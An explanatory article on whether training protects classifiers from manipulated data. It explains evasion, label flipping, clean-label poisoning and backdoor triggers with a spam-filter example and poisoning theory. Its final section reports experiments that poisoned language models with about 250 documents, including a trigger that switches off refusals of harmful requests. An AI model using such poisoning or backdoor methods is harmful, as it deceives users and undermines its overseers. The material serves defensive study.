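# Whether training alone protects a classifier from manipulated data

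## What training guarantees, and how a classifier's data can be manipulated

A classifier is a rule, learned from labelled examples, that assigns each input to one of several classes. Mail providers use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, and banks use them to sort loan applications. In many such settings, someone gains from a wrong answer. A spammer can reword a message until the filter lets it through, or interfere with the examples the filter learns from. The study of these attacks and of defences against them is called adversarial machine learning.

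Much of the early work concerned email. Adversarial examples are inputs altered, usually slightly, so that a classifier mislabels them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces their use against spam filters to 2004, and the poisoning of a spam filter's training data to 2008. Interest grew after 2013, when two groups independently found an effective way to compute adversarial examples for neural networks.

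An email filter also makes a convenient example for the whole subject. Suppose a company collects 110,000 messages that its staff have marked as spam or legitimate. It sets 10,000 of them aside at random and trains on the other 100,000. Software turns each message into a list of numbers, its features: here a one or a zero for each word in a fixed vocabulary, according to whether the word occurs. A learning algorithm then searches for the rule $f$ with the smallest average error on the training messages:

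$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ stands for the features of message $i$, $y_i$ for its label, and $\ell$ for a penalty on wrong answers. This is ordinary training, which fits a classifier to minimise its average error on the given examples and makes no allowance for an attacker. Each message has the same weight in the sum, regardless of who wrote or labelled it. The formula also doesn't measure error on future messages, which is why the company held out 10,000 messages.

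### What a test result proves

The company runs the finished filter on the 10,000 test messages and counts 100 mistakes, an observed error of 1% and a test accuracy of 99%. The true error, meaning the share of all future messages that the filter would get wrong, may differ from this by chance. An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits the difference. With $\hat e$ for the observed error on $n$ test messages and $e$ for the true error, it states that for any margin $t$

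$$\Pr\big(|\hat e - e| \ge t\big) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and $n$ to 10,000 gives $t = \sqrt{\ln 40 / 20{,}000} \approx 0.0136$. So at 95% confidence, the true error is within about 1.4 percentage points of the observed 1%, and therefore below about 2.4%. The 95% means that if the company repeated the exercise with fresh test sets, the interval would miss the true error at most one time in twenty. An exact binomial calculation would give a tighter range, roughly 0.8% to 1.2%, but Hoeffding's bound is simple and holds for any filter and any mix of mail.

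But it assumes that the test messages come independently from the same distribution as the mail the filter will later classify, and that the company chose the filter without using those messages. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) observed in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an earlier paper with the same title as the NIST taxonomy, that attackers often try to break such assumptions, including independence and a distribution that stays the same over time.

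Test messages may not be independent even if nobody attacks the filter, because spam arrives in campaigns. If the 10,000 test messages were 500 campaigns of 20 identical copies each, the company would have only 500 independent observations, and the margin would widen from 1.4 to about 6.1 points. Statisticians are familiar with this problem, and the company can fix it by removing duplicates or counting campaigns instead of messages, but messages written to defeat the filter raise a different problem.

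The true error $e$ is an average over the mail that people ordinarily send. If the filter passes any message containing a certain phrase, and that phrase occurs in one ordinary message in 100,000, the flaw adds at most a thousandth of a percentage point to $e$. There is about a 90% chance that none of the 10,000 test messages contains the phrase. A spammer who discovers the phrase will put it in every message, and the filter's error will be 100% on that spammer's mail. Hoeffding's inequality still holds, but it bounds an average over ordinary mail, and the spammer's messages are not a random sample of that mail.

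The quantity that would matter here is the probability that some permitted alteration of a message makes the filter wrong:

$$e_{\text{rob}} = \Pr\big(\text{there is an } x' \text{ with } d(x,x') \le \varepsilon \text{ and } f(x') \ne y\big)$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between messages, and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make to one input. Since the attacker can always leave the message alone, $e_{\text{rob}}$ is at least as large as $e$. It can be much larger, and a filter with 1% error on ordinary mail can have an $e_{\text{rob}}$ near 100%. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the same gap in general terms: a model's output may be as expected on test data from the original population and still change in unintended ways on perturbed examples.

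The company could also alter its test messages and count the errors again. This would give the filter's robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Hoeffding's inequality applies to that figure too, provided the company fixes the method of attack in advance. But the resulting bound covers only that method, and a cleverer attacker may find alterations that it missed.

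Tampering with the test set causes a different problem, because it hides the filter's errors. The company split one pool of messages at random, so whatever an attacker did to the pool affected both the training set and the test set. Suppose an attacker marked 550 spam messages from one campaign as legitimate. About 500 of them land in the training set and about 50 in the test set. The filter learns to pass the campaign, and the test counts those 50 decisions as correct because they match the attacker's labels. If the company observes 100 errors, it would have observed 150 with correct labels. Nobody is likely to notice the overall difference of half a percentage point, but the filter fails on every message from the campaign. A larger test set drawn from the same pool would not help, because it would only measure more precisely how well the filter agrees with the tampered labels.

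Test accuracy can help reveal some attacks. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attack meant to wreck the filter for everyone usually causes a large drop in standard performance measures, which monitoring can catch. However, the drop shows only when the filter is tested against labels the attacker has not touched, and only after the company has trained on the bad data.

### What an attacker can change

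It is useful to sort manipulations by the thing that the attacker changes, since this determines where a defence could act at all.

An attacker who can reach only the message being classified can attempt evasion, which means changing an input after training so that the classifier gets it wrong. Spammers did this long before researchers named it. Most of the attacks that Huang and colleagues found in use against deployed filters were evasion attacks, which disguised the words most typical of spam or added text not typical of it. More recent methods compute the change from the model's parameters. People who edit their own records to get a loan also change the input at decision time, although the edited record may be true.

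Poisoning is changing, adding or removing training examples before or during training so that the learned classifier misbehaves. Sometimes the attacker can change only the labels, which is called label flipping. In the company's case, an attacker could use a few hijacked staff accounts to mark hundreds of spam messages as "not spam" without changing their text.

Often the attacker controls the text but somebody else assigns the label. Huang and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam, by sending it messages containing an entire dictionary. Labelling these messages as spam was correct, but training on them raised the spam score of thousands of ordinary words, so the filter began to hold back legitimate mail. Researchers call this clean-label poisoning because every altered example still carries a label that looks correct, which means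 that checking the labels would not reveal the attack.

A backdoor is a response that a classifier learns to a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger, while its behaviour on other inputs stays the same. The attacker might add an odd footer to a few hundred spam messages, get them into the training set with the label "legitimate", and later add the same footer to any spam they want to get through. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and testing data, which here means the inputs the finished model receives, including those in live use. The company's test will not reveal the backdoor, even if nobody has tampered with its 10,000 messages, because none of them has the footer.

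The NIST taxonomy also covers attackers who alter the model's parameters or the training software's source code. These attackers do not need to manipulate the data, and they matter most to people who receive a classifier that someone else trained.

Vassilev and colleagues write that poisoning is difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over the training process. The cases they document mostly involve systems that kept learning from whatever data they received. Attackers sent millions of emails in large campaigns to try to mislead Gmail's spam filter. On VirusTotal, a service where people share suspected malware, somebody submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family, and the service then misclassified that family. A company filter that retrains every week on incoming mail is vulnerable to the same approach. A filter trained once on a carefully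 kept archive is much less vulnerable to poisoning, but just as vulnerable to evasion.

### Goals, knowledge and budget

Two attackers who both manipulate training data may want different results. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes was meant to make the filter block legitimate mail in general. If a filter blocks enough of it, the user will switch the filter off, and then the spam arrives too. Huang and colleagues also built a "focused" attack, which was meant to block a single message. In their example, a dishonest business owner wants a competitor's filter to block a customer's order. The attacker guesses words that the order will contain and sends the competitor spam full of them.

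The NIST taxonomy classifies general failure under "availability" and a chosen error under "integrity". It treats breaches of privacy as a separate goal, which doesn't affect whether decisions are correct. Huang and colleagues instead used "integrity" for harmful items getting through and "availability" for a flood of errors or blocked legitimate items. They put the choice between one target and many on a separate scale. The focused attack therefore falls into a different category in each paper.

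The amount of data an attacker must manipulate depends on the goal. Degrading the whole filter by flipping labels at random may require changing a large percentage of the training set, but an attacker who controls labels and wants one particular error can insert several mislabeled examples. The smaller attack also affects the test score less.

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no inside knowledge and may only be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attacks fall anywhere in between. Secrecy is not a reliable defense. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, and a spammer can often make queries by opening an account protected by the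 same filter. In one demonstration, researchers evaded a commercial email protection system from Proofpoint by training their own substitute model and using what they learned from it against the real one.

Real attackers do not always use optimisation. Investigators found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, and the attackers had made them with simple tricks such as cropping and blurring. Researchers still assume a white-box attacker when they test a defence, because a defence that only an expert can beat has still failed, and experts can publish their tools. The strongest white-box attack is the adaptive attack, which is designed to defeat a particular defence using knowledge of how it works.

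The last factor is how much data the attacker can add, which determines how much damage is possible. Huang and colleagues started with 10,000 training messages for the dictionary attack and 5,000 for the focused attack, half of them spam in each case. They let attack messages make up as much as 10% of the training set and found both attacks highly effective at small percentages. For the company's 100,000 messages, 1% is 1,000 emails, a trivial number for a spammer to send. If the classifier is retrained, an attacker can also add data gradually. In a separate experiment on a detector of network attacks, the same team added misleading traffic to the training data and increased it each week by a factor between 1.01 and 1.15. Faster increases raised the detector's rate of missed attacks within a few weeks, while slower ones took many weeks but were harder to notice.

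### The filter's threat model as four numbers

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker can change, by how much, with what knowledge and to what end. For the first two parts of that statement there is a compact notation. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, describe an attacker by four limits:

$$\rho = (m_{\mathrm p},\ \varepsilon_{\mathrm f},\ \varepsilon_{\mathrm l},\ \varepsilon_{\mathrm{te}})$$

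The attacker can change up to $m_{\mathrm p}$ training examples, moving the features of each by at most $\varepsilon_{\mathrm f}$ and the label by at most $\varepsilon_{\mathrm l}$. After training, the attacker can also move the input to be classified by at most $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{te}}$.

To use this, the company has to specify how it measures distance. If the features are which words occur in a message, the natural choice is to count the words that appear or disappear. The distance between two labels is 0 if they agree and 1 if they differ, so $\varepsilon_{\mathrm l}$ is 1 if the attacker can relabel messages and 0 if not. The threat model (500, 10, 1, 5) describes an attacker who can alter up to 500 of the 100,000 training messages by up to ten words each, can relabel those same messages, and can change up to five words in the message to be judged. The kinds of manipulation described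 above are special cases. The figures in this table are only illustrations.

| Manipulation | Training messages changed | Words changed in each | Label changed | Words changed in the judged message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Label flipping | 500 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean-label poisoning | 500 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Backdoor with false labels | 500 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 500 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

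Rose and Oprea call a classifier robust at a given input if its decision stays the same for every combination of changes within the four limits. They prefer to map all the combinations of limits for which this holds instead of reporting one number, because raising one limit can reduce how much of another kind of change the classifier tolerates. For example, a filter might withstand 500 altered training messages when the attacker can't edit the message being classified, but far fewer when the attacker can.

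The four numbers leave out the attacker's goal and knowledge. A proof that no change within the limits can alter a decision holds whatever the attacker wants or knows. But someone who tests the classifier by attacking it has to choose a goal and decide what information to use, so the omission matters a great deal there.

A more awkward omission for email is that the model lets the attacker change existing training examples but not insert or delete any, whereas the obvious move for a spammer is to send new messages. If the company always trains on a fixed number of messages, each one from the spammer takes the place of another, which is much like changing that other message with no limit on the words. The company should then set $\varepsilon_{\mathrm f}$ very high.

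Counting words is also a crude way to measure change in a text. Deleting "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while adding two hundred words of harmless padding may leave a sales pitch just as persuasive. A five-word limit on changes would exclude the padding, but spammers have no reason to stay within that limit. Assumed limits must reflect what senders and staff accounts can actually do, though it is tempting to choose limits that a favourite defence can handle.

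### Preventing, detecting and limiting

To respond to a threat model like this, the company can prevent some changes, for instance by restricting who may label messages or by keeping provenance, a verifiable record of where data came from and whether it has changed since. It can also try to detect changes, either before training, by looking for suspect examples and removing or correcting them (sanitization), or afterwards, by tracing a wrong decision back to the training messages that caused it. Finally, it can limit the effect of changes it neither prevented nor detected, by training the classifier so that a few hundred bad messages cannot change a decision.

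Success at one of these does not ensure success at the others. Tight control over labels does not stop a sender from rewording a message. A detector that finds most of the poisoned messages still misses some, and the company needs to know how much harm those can do. Limiting the effect of manipulation works even against changes that nobody has noticed, but only up to the amount of manipulation the defense was designed to withstand.

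European law distinguishes these tasks too. The European Commission's *Article 15*, which gives the text of that article of the EU AI Act, requires high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks, and it names both data poisoning and adversarial examples. It treats accuracy separately and requires providers to declare it in the instructions for use. A provider that declares high accuracy would therefore still have to deal with manipulation. The article sets no numerical threshold for resistance to attack, and the choice of measures depends on the circumstances and the risks.

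These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, moved the starting date to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in its Annex I. A system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples of high-risk use. An ordinary email filter would not normally count as high-risk, though a classifier that ranks emailed job applications might well.

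### Three meanings of "training alone"

Whether training alone protects the filter depends on what the phrase means, and people use it in at least three ways.

In its simplest sense, "training alone" can mean ordinary training. Nothing in that procedure protects the filter, because it minimises the average loss over a training set that includes the attacker's examples at full weight and none of the messages that attackers will alter later. The filter may still survive some attacks. For example, three flipped labels among 100,000 will probably have no important effect. But that would be luck with this particular data and attack, and the company could not infer it from the 99% test score.

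"Training alone" can also refer to training modified to resist attack. Adversarial training, for example, uses correctly labelled inputs that are altered during training to be as damaging as the perturbation budget allows. Against poisoning, a company can train many filters on separate parts of the data and combine their votes. These methods add protection only against particular changes, so a filter trained to withstand five altered words has no special defence against false labels. They also usually reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. Vassilev and colleagues describe past defences that looked sound under weak attacks but failed under stronger ones. They also note that widely used learning algorithms have no security proofs of the kind that cryptographers can give for some ciphers.

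Finally, the phrase can mean that the company trains the filter by either method and then relies on it without any outside check. The dispute is then about evidence, because a filter with a backdoor and a filter without one can both score 99% on the same clean test set, and a company that looks only at the score cannot tell which it has. Further evidence might come from an adaptive attack, from provenance records, or from a certificate, which is a proof that no manipulation within a stated threat model can change a given decision. Some modified training methods produce certificates as part of their normal operation, but training is still not enough in those cases, because a certificate holds only if the attacker stayed within the threat model. If it covers 500 altered messages, somebody has to establish that the attacker altered no more than 500, and that depends on how the company collected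 its mail and who had access to it.

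## Why training reproduces manipulated labels and examples

A few hundred false labels from an attacker can do far more harm than thousands of accidental ones. Most large training sets contain wrong labels even without an attack, since staff who sort thousands of emails sometimes click the wrong button, and two people may disagree about whether a newsletter is spam. Classifiers trained on such data often work well because accidental errors tend to cancel out, but an attacker can put errors where no others offset them.

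### Random errors average out

In 1988, Dana Angluin and Philip Laird published the standard result on accidental label errors. They assumed that one rule in a finite set of candidates is always correct, and that random noise flips each label independently with probability $\eta$. They proved that if $\eta$ is below one half, then given enough examples, the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels will very probably have a true error below any chosen positive threshold.

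The reason is a short calculation. A rule with true error $e$ disagrees with a noisy label if the rule is right and chance flipped the label, or if the rule is wrong and chance left the label alone. Its rate of disagreement is therefore

$$(1-e)\,\eta + e\,(1-\eta) = \eta + e\,(1-2\eta).$$

If random noise flips 20% of the labels, the perfect rule disagrees with 20% of them and a rule with a true error rate of 1% disagrees with 20.6%. The perfect rule still does better, and a large enough sample will show this. More noise narrows the gap. The number of examples the proof requires grows with $1/(1-2\eta)^2$, where $\eta$ is the noise rate, so 40% noise requires nine times as many examples as 20% noise. At 50% noise, the labels are random and the gap is zero.

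Real training falls short of this ideal because samples are limited and finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can take an impractical amount of computing. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, measured how much accuracy classifiers lost on two sets of small images, handwritten digits (MNIST) and items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). They trained three kinds of classifier on 8,000 images from each set, after giving random wrong labels to 5%, 10% or 20% of them, and tested on 2,000 untouched images. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, never lost more than 0.75 percentage points. The two linear classifiers lost more, but their largest loss was about 7 points, with 20% of the labels wrong.

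### Errors placed around a target

Angluin and Laird's proof requires the errors to be independent of the messages, but an attacker has no reason to choose errors that way. The effect of an attack is easiest to see in a five-nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores all the training messages and gives a new message the label that most of the five most similar stored messages have.

This classifier tolerates random label errors fairly well. Suppose a spam message has five neighbours that are all really spam, and 20% of all labels have been flipped at random. The majority vote is wrong only if at least three of the five labels were flipped, which has a probability of about 5.8%. With 25 neighbours, the probability falls to about 0.04%.

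An attacker can guarantee that this message gets through by flipping the labels of three of its five neighbours, which is 0.003% of the labels in the company's training set of 100,000 messages. If three labels were wrong by accident, the chance that all three belonged to those five neighbours would be about six in a hundred trillion. Collecting more mail does not help, because even in a set of ten million messages the target would have five neighbours, though different ones, and the attacker would still need to flip only three labels. Using 25 neighbours would force the attacker to flip 13 labels, but the filter would then base its decision on less similar messages.

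The attacker must know the target and control particular labels. The attack barely changes test accuracy, because the three labels affect only the few messages that have the labelled examples as neighbours.

Nearest-neighbour classifiers are an extreme case because each decision depends on so few examples. A linear classifier gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features present and chooses a class based on whether the total is above zero. Every training example affects the weights, so the rest of the data might outweigh a few false labels.

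In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of labels an attacker would have to change so that some linear classifier could fit the altered labels and also give a chosen test example the class the attacker wants. They proved that this problem is NP-complete, meaning no known method solves all large cases efficiently, so their software calculates lower and upper bounds instead. In one example using handwritten digits, relabelling two zeros as fours was enough for a linear classifier to label a third zero as a four.

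This example shows that such a classifier exists, but training on the altered labels might still produce a different one. The team therefore also flipped the labels their software had picked and retrained. For the digits, with 1,404 training examples, the software picked an average of 10.8 labels per target, and retraining gave the wanted answer for only 17% of targets. The method worked reliably on two other tasks, but it needed many more flips. To make a classifier confuse pullovers with shirts, the software flipped an average of 1,390 of 10,800 labels (13%) and succeeded for 98% of targets. For film review sentiment, it flipped about a quarter of 6,920 labels and succeeded for 99%.

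These flip counts are upper bounds, and an attacker who knew the training procedure might need fewer. On this evidence, though, linear classifiers are harder to mislead about one target than the two-label example suggests. On census data, flipping more labels than the software picked sharply reduced overall accuracy but did not make the attack more successful.

### How each kind of poisoning changes the weights

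A linear spam filter also makes it possible to follow an attack through training. Let the label $y$ be 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail, and let $p$ be the probability of spam that the filter currently assigns to a message. In logistic regression, a common way to train such a filter, each message changes the weight $w_j$ of word $j$ by

$$\Delta w_j = r\,(y - p)\,x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is 1 if the word occurs in the message and 0 if not, and $r$ is a small step size. Two things follow from this formula. A message affects only the weights of words it contains, and it affects them most when its label contradicts the filter's current estimate.

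**Label flipping.** Suppose the filter gives a spam message $p = 0.98$. With the correct label, the message raises the weights of its words by $0.02r$. If an attacker has relabelled it as legitimate, the message lowers them by $0.98r$, enough to cancel the effect of 49 correctly labelled messages like it. As $p$ falls during training, the imbalance shrinks because each correct label has more effect. If the words of a campaign occur in no other mail, the changes balance when $p$ equals the share of the campaign's messages labelled "spam". An attacker who relabels 300 of 500 copies therefore brings $p$ down to 0.4, and the filter lets the campaign through. The other 99,500 messages don't affect this result because they don't contain those words. If the campaign shares its vocabulary with other spam, that spam keeps the weights higher and the attacker must flip more labels.

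Khan and Abusaqer's experiment showed that flipped labels scattered across the training set reduce accuracy on clean test messages. If the flipped labels are concentrated in one campaign, accuracy falls only by that campaign's share of the mail.

In one example of clean-label poisoning, a spammer who wants to imitate a bank gets real notices from that bank into a company's training mail, where staff correctly mark them as legitimate. A fraudulent copy with a different link contains nearly the same words, so a filter that looks only at words will tend to give it a low spam score. The weakness is in the filter's features, which barely distinguish the copy from the original, and not in the notices or their labels.

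The formula also shows why many clean-label attacks are inefficient. If the filter already assigns a legitimate message $p = 0.02$, the correct label changes the weights very little. An attacker who wants a strong effect must write borderline messages, such as a genuine newsletter full of sales language that the filter scores at $p = 0.6$. Whether test accuracy falls depends on which words the attacker uses. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes used so many ordinary words that it affected legitimate mail in general, while the fake bank notice affects only mail that resembles it.

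**Backdoors.** Suppose the training set contains 500 spam messages with the odd footer and the label "legitimate". At first the footer has a weight of zero and the filter gives these messages a high $p$, so training on each one lowers the weights of all its words. Correctly labeled spam contains most of those words, and training on it raises their weights again. But no correctly labeled message contains the footer, so its weight keeps falling until the filter passes the poisoned messages. If the other words in a typical spam message add up to a score of 4, the footer's weight must fall below −4. The attacker can then get other spam with a score of up to 4 past the filter by adding the footer.

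In a message without the footer, $x_j$ is 0 and the weight has no effect, so a backdoor can leave the score on clean test messages almost unchanged. For the same reason, adding clean mail to the training set does little to dilute the attack. Extra clean mail does weaken the backdoor if the training objective includes a penalty on large weights, which many developers add. The footer's weight then settles where the effect of the poisoned messages balances the penalty, and this effect is proportional to their share of the training set.

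To test a backdoor attack, Khan and Abusaqer put a white 3×3-pixel square in a corner of some training images and relabelled those images as class 0. The table compares this attack with random label flips on the digits. Each attack altered 20% of the training images.

| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | After random label flips | After backdoor poisoning | Images with the square assigned to class 0 |
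|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.05% | 83.00% | 89.80% | 98.84% |
| Linear support vector machine | 84.00% | 79.05% | 82.85% | 99.56% |
| Random forest | 94.75% | 94.00% | 94.25% | 100% |

The random forest tolerated random errors best but learned the backdoor perfectly, so resistance to one does not reliably predict resistance to the other. With 5% of the images altered, the backdoor still worked on at least 96.7% of triggered images in both data sets, and no classifier lost more than 0.7 points of accuracy. The study used a single random seed, so differences of a fraction of a point could be due to chance. Because 5% is a large share for an attacker to alter, these results give little indication of how small a successful attack can be.

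### Limits that no learning algorithm can avoid

All these examples concern particular learning algorithms, but Michael Kearns and Ming Li showed in a 1993 paper that there is a limit to what any algorithm can do against manipulated data. In their model, each training example has a fixed probability $\beta$ of coming from an attacker, who can choose both its content and its label.

Suppose 95,000 of the company's 100,000 training messages are honest, and 5,000 of the honest ones are airline offers, which the staff consider legitimate. The attacker supplies the other 5,000 messages, all airline offers labeled "spam". The training set now contains 5,000 airline offers with each label. It would be identical if the staff considered airline offers spam and the attacker had supplied the 5,000 labeled "legitimate". No algorithm can tell these two situations apart, however much computing power it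 has, and more data collected in the same way would not help.

Whatever the filter does with airline offers, it will be wrong in one of the two situations, and airline offers make up 5,000 of every 95,000 honest messages, or about 5.3%. In general, the attacker can do this to any kind of mail whose share of honest messages is at most

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.05$, no algorithm can guarantee an error below about 5.3% with better than even confidence. The company may get a lower error if its mail or its attacker isn't the worst case, but it can't promise one without a further assumption, such as a trusted source for some of the labels. Random flips at the same 5% rate impose no such limit, because they fall on all kinds of mail and leave the majority label of each kind intact.

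Kearns and Li's attacker has no particular target. In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) studied an attacker who sees the training set and the message to be classified, then replaces up to a fraction $\eta$ of the training examples. They count a message as an error if any such replacement would make the classifier get it wrong, so the error rate is the share of messages the attacker could successfully target.

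Their answer depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how flexible a class of rules is. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if, for every possible way of labelling them, it contains a rule that gives exactly those labels. The VC dimension $d$ is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, suppose each rule in a class labels a message spam if it has more than some number of exclamation marks. The class contains rules that label a message with three exclamation marks spam and rules that don't. But no rule in the class can label one message spam and pass another with as many exclamation marks or more, so the VC dimension is 1. For linear rules over a vocabulary of $k$ words, with an adjustable threshold, it is $k+1$.

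Hanneke and colleagues proved that if some rule in the class is perfect, the smallest error that a learning algorithm can guarantee against this attacker is proportional to $d\eta$. An example shows why the VC dimension matters. Suppose the company receives 20 rare kinds of mail, each with exactly 100 messages in the training set, and the label of one kind reveals nothing about the labels of the others. An attacker who can replace 100 of the 100,000 messages, or 0.1%, can replace all the honest examples of only one kind with falsely labelled ones, but can choose any of the 20. The 20 kinds together make up 2% of the mail, 20 times the corrupted fraction.

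The guarantee quickly becomes useless for flexible classifiers. A linear filter over 50,000 words has a VC dimension of 50,001, so $d\eta$ reaches 1 when the attacker controls two of 100,000 messages. The lower bound applies to a specially constructed distribution and never exceeds an error of 1%, so the theorem does not imply that two messages would ruin a real filter. The constants in Hanneke and colleagues' upper and lower bounds also differ greatly. Their algorithm for reaching the upper bound combines the votes of classifiers trained on separate parts of the data, rather than fitting one classifier to all of it.

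The problem is harder when even the best rule makes some mistakes, as it does when people disagree about the labels. Suppose 10,000 people receive the same newsletter, and each is equally likely to mark it as spam or as legitimate. The number who mark it as spam will usually be within 100 of 5,000, so flipping about 100 labels is usually enough to reverse the majority. An attacker who knows how a given recipient regards the newsletter can therefore make the majority disagree with that recipient. Hanneke and colleagues proved that an attacker can make any learning algorithm that doesn't use randomness err at least about twice as often as the best rule.

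Randomising the learning algorithm helps to some extent. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) proved that a randomised algorithm can keep the additional error to about $\sqrt{d\eta}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, and that none can do better in general. If $d\eta$ is 0.01, this bound is about 0.1, so disagreement about labels can make a small amount of poisoning about ten times as harmful. Their algorithm chooses a rule at random, favouring rules with fewer training errors, so a slight change in the data only slightly changes each rule's chance of being chosen.

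### Backdoors as spare capacity

For a fixed number of poisoned examples, $\eta$ shrinks as the training set grows, and so does Hanneke and colleagues' bound. This is consistent with the footer example, where additional honest mail gave no protection. Their theorem assumes the target is drawn from the ordinary distribution of mail, in which the footer never occurs, so it gives no guarantee for messages with the footer. It also concerns the best possible algorithm, not ordinary training.

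Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, developed a theory for this case. They define memorisation capacity, which measures how much a classifier could memorise beyond the true rule without changing any decision on ordinary inputs. It is the largest number of separate sets of unusual inputs that can have any combination of labels while some rule in the class still agrees with the true rule on ordinary data. It lies between zero and the VC dimension, inclusive.

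In the email example, suppose a linear filter has weights for 50,000 words and ordinary mail uses only 49,000 of those words. The other 1,000 weights can take any value, and each could hold a separate backdoor. Spare capacity can exist even if ordinary inputs leave no obvious gaps. Manoj and Blum's example is a class of rules that divide the numbers from 0 to 1 into intervals with alternating labels. If the true rule needs fewer intervals than the class allows, a classifier can use the extra ones to mislabel isolated points, which an ordinary random input has zero probability of hitting.

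They proved that a backdoor attack is possible if the memorisation capacity for the available triggers is at least one, and impossible if it is zero. When an attack is possible, the number of poisoned examples that suffices is of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{adv}}}\left(d + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

where $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the share of triggered inputs on which the attacker will accept failure and $\delta$ is the probability that the whole attack fails. The number of clean examples does not appear. According to this theory, an attacker needs a certain number of poisoned examples, however small a share of the data they are.

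The theory rests on strong assumptions. Some rule in the class must classify all ordinary data correctly, both classes must be reasonably common, and the trigger must not change the true class of an input. The learner must also find a rule with no errors on the training set, including the poisoned examples. Manoj and Blum show that a learner can avoid some attacks by accepting only rules that keep the classes a certain distance apart. If the trigger is smaller than that distance, no such rule fits a sufficiently poisoned training set, and the failure to find one is a warning.

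*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* reaches a different conclusion about the share of poisoned data. Seddik and Seddik (2026) analyse a simple classifier whose ordinary inputs vary at random in every direction, including the direction of the trigger, so honest examples limit how far training can rely on the trigger. An attacker who poisons a smaller share $\pi$ of one class needs a trigger of greater strength $\alpha$, meaning one that changes the input more. For a classifier with fixed features, the necessary strength is proportional to $\pi^{-1/2}$, so an attacker with a hundredth of the poisoned data needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the classifier also learns its own features, as neural networks do, the strength is proportional to $\pi^{-1/4}$, and the same attacker needs a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong. In both cases the effect on clean accuracy is of the order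 of $\pi^2$, which is very small when $\pi$ is small.

The two theories differ mainly in what they assume about the trigger. If the trigger is something ordinary data never contains, the number of poisoned examples matters. Their share of the training data also matters if the trigger is a faint change that ordinary variation can hide. An unusual footer is close to the first case, and a slight tint across a photograph is closer to the second.

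### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on how the number and share of poisoned examples affect training. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 language models from scratch. Language models learn to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. These had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. The researchers gave larger models more text, as developers usually do, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into it.

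Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens. The documents were meant to make the finished model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. Training the two smaller sizes on half or twice the usual amount of text made little difference.

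These results support the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, but 250 is not a threshold for classifiers. The models generated text, and each poisoned document gave them far more training than a labelled example would give a classifier. Each document contained at least 400 random tokens after the trigger, and the model learned from predicting every one. The 250 documents therefore supplied at least 100,000 predictions to learn from, whereas 250 emails give a spam filter only 250 labels. But a filter only has to learn one wrong label for the trigger, which may be easier than learning to produce gibberish. The experiment cannot show which difference matters more.

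A second experiment by the same team is closer to classification, because complying or refusing resembles a choice between two classes. The researchers further trained a model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests, except when the request contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

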